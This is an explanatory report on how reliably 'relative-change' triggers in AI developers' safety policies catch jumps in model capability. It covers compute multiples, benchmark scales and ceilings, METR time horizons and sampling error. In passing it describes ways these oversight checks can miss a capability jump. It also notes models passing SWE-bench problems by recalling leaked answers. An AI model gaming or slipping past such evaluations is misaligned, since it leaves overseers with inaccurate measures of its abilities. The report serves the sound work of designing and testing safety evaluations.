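# How reliable are triggers that fire when an AI model's test scores jump?

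## What a relative-change trigger is and why developers use one

A relative-change trigger is a safety rule that requires an AI developer to act when a model's measured capability, or a stand-in such as the computation used to develop it, exceeds an earlier model's by a set proportion. The required action is usually deeper testing, but it could also be a published risk analysis, stronger safeguards or a delay. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, each included such a rule in their first safety policies in 2023 and 2024, but all three have since removed the numerical thresholds.

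A developer normally applies such a rule to the score from a capability evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, run under stated conditions. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions that allows a comparison between models. The baseline is the earlier score or model in the comparison.

For example, a developer might have a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, of which its current model solves 40. The developer requires a full safety assessment whenever a new model scores at least 25% above that baseline. Since 25% of 40 is 10, the trigger fires when a new model solves at least 50 tasks.

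But the new model's score is only a sample of its ability. On a second run, or on 100 different tasks of the same kind, it would probably solve a few more or a few fewer. Its true rate is the share of such tasks it would solve if testing were unlimited. Suppose the old model's true rate really is 40%, and the developer cares about any true rise of a quarter or more. There are then four possible outcomes.

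| Outcome | New model's true rate | Tasks solved in the test | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 55% | 54 | Fires |
| False alarm | 44% | 51 | Fires |
| Miss | 53% | 48 | Stays silent |
| Correct silence | 42% | 41 | Stays silent |

A false alarm leads the developer to run an unnecessary assessment, while a miss lets it release a much more capable model without one. The developer can't detect either error from the score, because a model that solves 51 tasks could have a true success rate of 44% or 55%.

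### Other ways to decide when to act

An absolute threshold requires action when a model reaches a fixed level, whether it got there suddenly or gradually. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had several, called Capability Thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

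Anthropic used the two kinds of rule together. It first ran a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. If it was, the company ran more resource-intensive tests to compare the model with the absolute thresholds. If it wasn't, the model needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer ordered some.

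With a fixed testing interval, developers test on a schedule, regardless of how much their models have changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

Researchers also run trials in which some participants use the model and others have only ordinary resources, then compare how far each group gets with a task such as laboratory work. These trials come much closer to measuring the harm in question than a benchmark does, but they are slow. In explaining why it had rewritten its policy, Anthropic (2026) described supporting an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk. The results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

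Absolute thresholds have also caused problems. In the same explanation, Anthropic wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Because its models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

Relative-change triggers appeal to developers in large part because a developer may be able to tell that a model is clearly better than the last one without knowing how close it is to some dangerous level. For example, one of Anthropic's absolute thresholds was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. By February 2026, Anthropic reported, confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report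 for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. This is a relative-change trigger, though it has no numerical threshold.

### The argument for trusting a silent trigger

The argument for letting a developer skip the full assessment when the trigger does not fire seems to depend on four premises. This is a reconstruction of the argument, and the wording does not come from any company's policy.

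1. The developer assessed the last model and judged its risk acceptable.
2. A small rise in capability brings only a small rise in risk.
3. The measure tracks the capability that matters.
4. The rule detects a change of the size that matters.

If all four hold and the trigger doesn't fire, the new model's risk is close to that of the old one, and the developer can go ahead without a full assessment. If the trigger does fire, the developer can't use this argument to skip the full assessment, but the alarm isn't evidence that the new model is dangerous.

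The premise that the last model was acceptable leaves open how far that model was from the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, addressed this with a buffer. The company was to test at every fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and to design the tests so that a model that passed was still a factor of six away from the dangerous level. A model that passed with exactly that buffer would still be a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) short of the dangerous level when the next test came due.

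In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It dropped the figure. By version 2.2, all that remained was a footnote that let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase if a model came out just barely below a threshold. That is sensible, but it requires someone to distinguish "just barely below" from "comfortably below", and the buffer was supposed to make that distinction.

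Risk may rise in steps, so the premise most open to challenge is that small rises in capability bring small rises in risk. Suppose a harmful project has ten independent stages, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each stage right 80% of the time completes the project about 11% of the time. At 90% per stage, it completes the project about 35% of the time. The single-stage score has risen by an eighth, while the chance of the full harm has more than tripled. A trigger set at a 25% rise in the single-stage score would not fire. These figures are illustrative, and real projects do not have ten equally hard, independent stages, but the pattern requires only that failure at one stage can stop the whole project. The problem is worse when the model cannot do one of the stages at all, because the risk stays at zero until the model learns that stage.

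Capability itself could also jump. In the October 2024 review, Anthropic judged that its missing buffer posed minimal risk "at present" because capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. That entry acknowledges a possibility and does not report an observed jump.

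A relative-change trigger can be set low, so that it fires well before a step is likely, and backed by an absolute threshold that catches the dangerous level directly. This helps when the developer has some idea of where the steps are, but much less when a step lies just above the baseline and nobody knows, because the model could then cross it without setting off even a low trigger. The trigger's reliability therefore depends on the last full assessment, especially its estimate of how far away the next step was.

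### Rules that used compute and the calendar

The premises about measurement depend on what a developer chooses to measure, and the first policies mostly used effective compute. If a new training method gets as much out of one unit of computation as the old method got out of three, and the company also doubles the computation it uses, effective compute rises sixfold.

Anthropic's version 2.2 defines a rise by a factor of K as the improvement on relevant tasks that the company would have got by training the baseline model with K times the computation. To apply this definition, a developer needs a trend line that relates computation to performance. It measures the new model's performance, finds that level on the line and reads off the corresponding computation. The fourfold rule was therefore a trigger on test performance, with the size of the jump expressed in terms of computation. Anthropic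 called the method an open research question and reserved the right to replace it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute describes a pretrained model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model further with fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. Anthropic had no metric for those later gains, so it added the three-month interval to cover them.

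In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Its most recent evaluations had finished three days late, but that was a minor delay. The more important reason, given in the changelog for version 3.4, was that the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Some evaluations from the first year had also lacked basic elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability.

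The other two companies chose different thresholds. In the December 2023 test version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind, in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, aimed to evaluate at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

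In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example of a year of ordinary progress in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, a twofold trigger fires about every 3.8 months, a fourfold trigger every 7.6 months and a sixfold trigger every 9.8 months. These intervals are calculated from Anthropic's example and assume steady growth. No company has published them. If they are anywhere near right, the calendar clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have come due before the compute clauses, even after Anthropic moved to six months. The compute clauses would have mattered mainly in an unusually fast year.

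OpenAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their multiples in 2025. OpenAI's revised framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Google DeepMind moved to regular evaluation and, later that year, to a fresh risk assessment when a new version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Both policies still involve comparing a model with its predecessor, but each company decides what counts as "significant" or "material".

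### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-documented case of a capability jump that did not set off a numerical trigger is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. In an internal Anthropic coding test, models were given a description of a bug or missing feature in an open-source project and had to change the code so that it passed hidden checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, previously Anthropic's strongest model.

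That is a rise of 26 percentage points, or 68% over the baseline. Benchmark triggers set at 25% and 50% would both have fired. But the trigger in force was the fourfold rise in effective compute, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach.

Whether that was a miss depends on which change matters. For anyone concerned with how much programming a model can do, the difference was large and the compute rule did not fire. Anthropic was concerned with catastrophic risk. It tested the model for dangerous capabilities anyway, found that it stayed below the company's safety thresholds, and left its safeguards at the existing level. By that standard, the rule was right not to fire. The judgment depends on where the developer draws the line between changes that matter and those that don't, which the fourfold figure does not settle.

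The case does weaken the premise that the measure tracks the capability that matters. A likely explanation for the gap is that much of the improvement came from training after pretraining, and effective compute captures those gains poorly. If so, the problem remains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes a related point about pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model to write code and solve science problems. A trigger tied to loss would miss gains from that stage, however precisely the developer measured loss.

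This case shows that when two reasonable measures are applied to the same pair of models, one can cross its trigger while the other doesn't, but a single case isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

### What the 2026 rules contain

Anthropic's policy no longer uses a multiple. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For models that only its own staff use, Anthropic compares risks instead of capabilities. It must publish within 30 days of determining that a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models already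 analyzed.

Comparing risks directly is better in theory because it doesn't assume that risk rises smoothly with capability, but risk is the hardest thing to measure. The phrase "significantly more capable" is also loose enough to allow opposite decisions. A person applying it in 2024 could have called for an analysis because of the jump from 38% to 64%, whatever the compute figure was, or could have decided that the jump was not significant. An outsider who disagreed with the second decision would have had no number with which to object. Unlike the fourfold rule, "significantly more capable" has no error rate that anyone can calculate until someone says how large a difference is significant.

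Other commitments and proposals from 2026 use different kinds of rule:

- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" on loss and other measurements, and hold back from crossing each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a milestone. As Kaplan describes the plan, it is a ladder of absolute thresholds.
- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. Anthropic's own version is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, against the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive wants in law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Both are fixed intervals.
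- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would have the US government track capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Regulators would use it to adjust the minimum shares of computing power that companies must spend on serving outside customers and on openly published safety work. Their high-level proposal attaches no percentage to a rise in the index.

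Anthropic also has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but it concerns speed rather than the gap between two models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

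None of these policies and proposals contains a rule like "act if the score on this benchmark rises by 25%", though laws or company policies not covered here may. As far as these documents show, the percentage trigger is hypothetical, so there is no record of past alarms to check for false ones. Its error rates have to be estimated from researchers' measurements of how much benchmark scores vary when the model stays the same.

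## How the scoring scale changes the size of a jump

A rule that requires action "if the score rises by 25%" depends on how the developer measures the rise. There are at least four common methods, and which of two jumps is larger can depend on the method. The developer has to choose one before it can work out how often noise alone would set off the trigger.

Let p₁ be the baseline score and p₂ the new score, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The size of the change is then one of these:

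- the difference in percentage points, p₂ − p₁
- the ratio of the scores, p₂ / p₁, so that a ratio of 1.25 is a 25% relative rise
- the share of the remaining errors that the new model removes, (p₂ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)
- the change in log-odds, ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)], where ln is the natural logarithm

A model's odds are the number of tasks it solves for each one it fails, so a model that solves 80% of its tasks and fails 20% has odds of 4.

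| Change in score | Percentage points | Relative rise | Errors removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.42 |
| 80% to 84% | 4 | 5% | 20% | 0.27 |
| 38% to 64% | 26 | 68% | 42% | 1.06 |

A 25% relative trigger would require a developer to act on a rise from 2% to 3% but not on a rise from 80% to 84%. With a trigger at three percentage points, or at a tenth of the remaining errors, only the second rise would require action. A log-odds trigger of 0.25 would fire in both cases. The last row shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump on Anthropic's internal coding test, which is large on every scale. The choice of scale matters most for smaller changes and for scores near either end.

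The change in log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the new score to the old one, plus the logarithm of the ratio of the old error rate to the new one. The first term makes up almost all of the change when scores are near zero, and the second does when they are near 100%. The change is the same size whether a developer reports successes or failures. Relative change depends on which is reported, since a move from 80% to 84% is a 5% rise in successes and a 20% fall in failures.

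The right scale depends on how a success rate turns into harm. Suppose someone wants a model to do one harmful task, can try as often as they like, and can tell when an attempt has worked. At a 2% success rate they need 50 attempts on average, and at 3% they need 33. The ratio between the success rates matters here, so a rise of one point is useful. But if the model has to get through every stage without a retry, as in the earlier ten-stage example, the error rate matters more. Going from 80% to 84% per stage would raise its chance of finishing by 63%.

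### Ceilings and floors

A trigger set at a 20% relative rise can't fire from a baseline of 90%, because the score would have to reach 108%. In general, a trigger set at a relative rise of r can't fire once the baseline is above 1 / (1 + r). That limit is 83% for a 20% trigger, 80% for a 25% trigger and 50% for a trigger that requires the score to double.

The trigger loses sensitivity long before that. These are the changes that a 25% trigger requires from different baselines:

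| Baseline | Score needed | Percentage points | Errors removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 1 | 1% | 0.23 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 | 17% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 75% | 15 | 38% | 0.69 |
| 78% | 97.5% | 19.5 | 89% | 2.40 |
| 90% | 112.5% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

On the log-odds scale, the same rule requires about ten times as much improvement from a baseline of 78% as from one of 4%. If a developer keeps both the benchmark and the percentage fixed, the rule will therefore miss more jumps as the developer's models get better. A safety rule should do the opposite, because later models are probably more dangerous.

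When scores are close to zero, false alarms are the bigger problem. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, a model that solves two tasks has doubled the score of a previous model that solved one. If the previous model solved none, the ratio is undefined, so the rule needs a separate clause for the first success. It isn't obvious what that clause should require, because the first success might be the early warning the developer wanted, or it might be luck.

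On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that guesses every time scores about 25%. A rise from 30% to 35% is a relative rise of 17%, but the part of the score above guessing doubles, from 5 points to 10. A developer that subtracts the guessing rate first will therefore measure a relative rise of 100% instead of 17%.

If the trigger measures the share of errors removed instead, the problem moves to low scores. A model that starts at 2% would have to reach 21.6% to remove a fifth of its errors, so its score could rise tenfold, to 20%, without setting off the trigger.

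A log-odds trigger works better across the range of scores. If it were set to fire at a rise of 0.4, it would fire when a score rose from 2% to about 3%, from 40% to 50%, from 80% to 86%, or from 90% to 93%. But it is still unreliable at the extremes. Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% and 100%, so statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to each count. With that correction, going from no solved tasks to one out of 100 raises the log-odds by 1.1, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump from 38% to 64%. A rule on any of these scales should also require a minimum number of additional solved tasks, which depends on the sampling error.

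### Benchmarks with broken tasks

These calculations assume that a perfect model would score 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that gets everything right will score 95%. Tasks that nobody can solve also lower the highest achievable score.

The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model has to fix a reported issue, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewers per problem, to filter out unfair ones.

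Even so, many unfair problems got through. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on implementation details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function by a name that a solver could only have guessed.
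- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to problems that o3 found hard, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number 82, or 16.4% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a 25% relative trigger could not fire from baselines above about 67%, rather than 80%. OpenAI did not calculate this ceiling, and it described the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable and 83.6% is only a rough guide.

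The ceiling also changes how large a jump below it looks. OpenAI noted that the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That is a relative rise of 8%, and it removed 24% of the remaining errors. If the most a model could fairly score was 83.6%, the same rise would have removed 69% of the errors that any model could have removed. The 8% figure suggests slow progress, while the 69% figure suggests that the benchmark is nearly used up.

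Models can also get past the ceiling if their training data included the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for at least some problems.

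Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise. A trigger could therefore fire on a jump of that size just because the new model had seen more of the answers. Memory may not have caused the six-month rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 problems that work reliably on its own system.

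In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from the 80.9% that OpenAI had cited in February. That is a relative rise of 16%. A 25% trigger could not have fired, because it would have required a score above 100%. In log-odds, the rise is 1.29, larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Some of the rise may come from memorization, and the two scores came from different test setups. Still, a developer using the 25% trigger would have had no alert for one of the benchmark's largest jumps in log-odds.

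### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. Benchmarks now saturate within a few years, and sometimes within months.

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert-level questions across many disciplines, designed to be hard for AI. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model had tools, so the change in test setup probably explains some of the difference, but either way only 25.8 points of the scale remain. The largest possible relative rise from 74.2% is 35%, so a trigger set at a 50% relative rise, which would have fired at 12% in early 2025, can no longer fire. A 25% trigger would need a score of about 93%, and any wrong answers in the key would make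 that harder to reach.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 70.3% on its standard setup in November, so they were in the range where a relative trigger works well for only a few months. At that speed, a percentage written into a policy could be out of date before the policy is next revised. A developer can switch to a harder benchmark or to a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but it then has to retest the old model to get a baseline.

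### Time horizons

Another option is a scale with no fixed top, such as the time horizon used by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because a single benchmark can't meaningfully compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

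As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, α is the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

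The left side of the equation is the log-odds. If all models share the same β, each doubling of the time horizon raises a model's log-odds by β on every task. If β were, say, 0.6, a model whose horizon grew from four hours to eight would improve from 50% to about 65% on four-hour tasks. A trigger that fires when the time horizon doubles is therefore equivalent to one that fires when the log-odds rise by β.

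A horizon can always double in principle, because some task always takes twice as long. In practice, METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to measure a horizon, and it has few very long ones. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that took people eight hours or more, up from 14. When a model solves most of the long tasks, few are left for estimating the length at which it starts to fail.

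The intervals are very wide. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve to each one. A sample with few of the hard tasks gives a much longer horizon.

| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |
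| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from the smaller suite, and METR (2026) gave them in a note on the limitations of its method. Claude Mythos Preview has a narrower interval, but when METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite. David Rein of METR had already written about the Opus 4.6 result, in a post that Understanding AI quoted, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

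### What a doubling trigger could conclude

Suppose a developer must act when the estimated time horizon doubles. The estimate rose by a factor of about 2.5 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so the trigger fires. The intervals overlap too much to confirm that the true horizon doubled, but other evidence points to a real improvement. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally because the test suite was nearly saturated, but still concluded that forecasts made less than two months earlier were much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The measurement was good enough to show that the new model was better, but not to show the size of the improvement, which the trigger depends on.

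From Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate rose from 12 hours to at least 16. A doubling would be 24 hours, so on these estimates the trigger doesn't fire. Even if the 12-hour baseline were exact, the new model's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours would include no change (12 hours), a doubling (24) and a quadrupling (48), so the developer learns almost nothing from the trigger not firing. Comparing the two models task by task would remove some of the noise they share, but it can't make up for missing long tasks.

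The developer could instead apply the rule to one end of the interval. If it waits until the bottom of the interval is twice the baseline, there will be few false alarms. But the bottom of the Mythos interval is 53% of the estimate, so with intervals of that shape, the estimate would have to reach almost four times an exactly known baseline before the trigger fired. At one doubling every four months, that would take over seven months. If the developer acts when the top of the interval is twice the baseline, it will rarely miss a doubling, but the trigger would fire even when the estimate had fallen by 40%.

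Doubling is even harder to measure from a baseline of 16 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the longest tasks in that suite took people about 30 hours, so any estimate of 32 hours would come from extending the curve beyond the tasks. Unlike a percentage trigger at 90%, this trigger could still fire, but whether it did would depend largely on the shape of the curve.

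Doublings of the time horizon may also represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in ability would produce several doublings and could cause false alarms.

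Current models are well past 30 minutes, so that flat region no longer matters for a trigger. Another could appear among longer tasks, but nobody can know until models have attempted enough of them. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their own estimates of ability track METR's published horizons very closely, more closely than they track the corrected horizons. This helps a trigger, because the published numbers may measure improvement fairly consistently even if they are wrong as hours.

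Errors in the human times have a similar effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An absolute threshold of, say, 40 hours would then be badly off. But if the error shifts both models' horizons by the same factor, it cancels when a developer divides one by the other. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR's harder tasks had stronger human testers. If they did, the error would grow with task length and would not cancel.

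METR extended the scale in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the new suite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to press coverage summarized in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

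A work week is about 40 hours, or 2.5 times the 16 hours at which the old suite became unreliable. Because the two figures come from different tasks, a developer would have to test the older model on the new suite before counting this as another doubling. The longer tasks let a doubling trigger work at longer horizons for now. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, which is Faisal's rate, a 40-hour horizon would pass 160 hours in a little over seven months, and METR would need tasks that take people a month.

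The update also included a task that is harder to grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. The baseline on that task is zero, so a relative trigger would not work, because a relative increase from zero is undefined. A developer would have to decide in advance whether one useful evaluation is enough to require action.

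## Sampling error in a score and in the change between two scores

How often a relative-change trigger fires when nothing has changed depends mainly on the number of questions and the baseline score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic, sets out the statistics for comparing AI models on a benchmark. It doesn't discuss triggers, so the error rates below are new calculations that extend its formulas.

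### The error in one score

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unlimited pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of questions the model gets right and n is the number of questions. For a model that solves 40 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true rate about 95% of the time. Here that range is roughly 30% to 50%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

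Someone who cares only about these 100 tasks can ignore the pool they were drawn from. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that the two need different calculations. A safety trigger almost always concerns the wider universe. For example, the worry behind a 33-question bioweapons test is that a model could also help with questions that aren't on the test.

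### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or put the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get all the questions about it wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the formula for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the model tends to succeed or fail on both.

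The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34, making the test about as precise as one with 1,040 independent questions. On MGSM, which has each of 250 math problems in ten languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.9. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

These differences arise because grouping multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using real results from a benchmark that generated many variants of each math problem from a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw. With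 100 problems from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the right score 51% of the time.

Programming tasks from the same project are much less alike. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories. In Qiu's analysis of 129 AI systems, scores on 40 of these tasks typically varied by 7.1 points when the tasks were drawn at random and by 9.0 points when they all came from two repositories.

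With only a few groups, a developer can't measure this problem from the test itself. Intervals based on resampling whole repositories contained the right score 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one. But a developer that uses a relative-change trigger must have tested an earlier model. Qiu found that results from ten earlier systems predicted the extra variation for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

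### Question noise and answer noise

A model may also answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (question variance + answer variance / K) / n

K is the number of times the model answers each question. Question variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and answer variance measures how much its answers to the same question vary, on average. Increasing K reduces only the sampling error that comes from answer variance.

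Suppose the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The question variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, so the developer needs more questions to reduce it further.

Miller advises against trying to remove answer noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. On a true-or-false test, a model at zero temperature always gives its likelier answer, so a question it used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right. In his example, this triples the question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

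In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In comparisons between two models on the same questions, answer noise was usually larger than question noise. On CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, most of the noise was answer noise at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same, which fits Miller's warning. Wang also found that a simple statistical model predicts the total noise well on most benchmarks. Under this model, question noise and answer noise each make up half of the variance of a single score.

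Many error bars come from running the same questions several times. If a developer runs a benchmark ten times and the score moves by a point, it learns how much the score varies from run to run, but not how much it would vary with other questions.

### Comparing two models question by question

When two models answer different questions, the errors in their scores are independent and the variances add up. With equal standard errors, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of either score. But when both models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set will lower both scores, and some of the error cancels:

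(standard error of the difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the two models' question-by-question results. This is a paired comparison, which takes almost no extra work but requires the developer to have kept the old model's results for each question.

Miller's example of the benefit of pairing seems to contain an arithmetic error. He takes two models whose chances of success on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no answer noise, and writes that pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9. The covariance is 1/24, and subtracting it twice from 1/6 leaves 1/12, so pairing halves the variance instead of reducing it by a third.

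Wang's rule of thumb for real models is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Having the models answer each question many times and averaging the results reduces the error further. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

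The six-point rise on SWE-bench Verified described earlier, from 74.9% to 80.9%, is consistent with a true rise of anywhere from 1 to 11 points if the scores are treated as two separate samples of 500 tasks. Under Wang's rule of thumb, the range narrows to between 2 and 10 points. Neither range accounts for groups of tasks or for leaked answers.

### The smallest change a test can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test will detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. For a paired comparison that allows a 5% false-alarm rate, Miller's formula is:

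minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n]

Here ω² is the question noise left after pairing, σ₁² and σ₂² are the two models' answer variances, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5%) and 0.84 (for the 80%).

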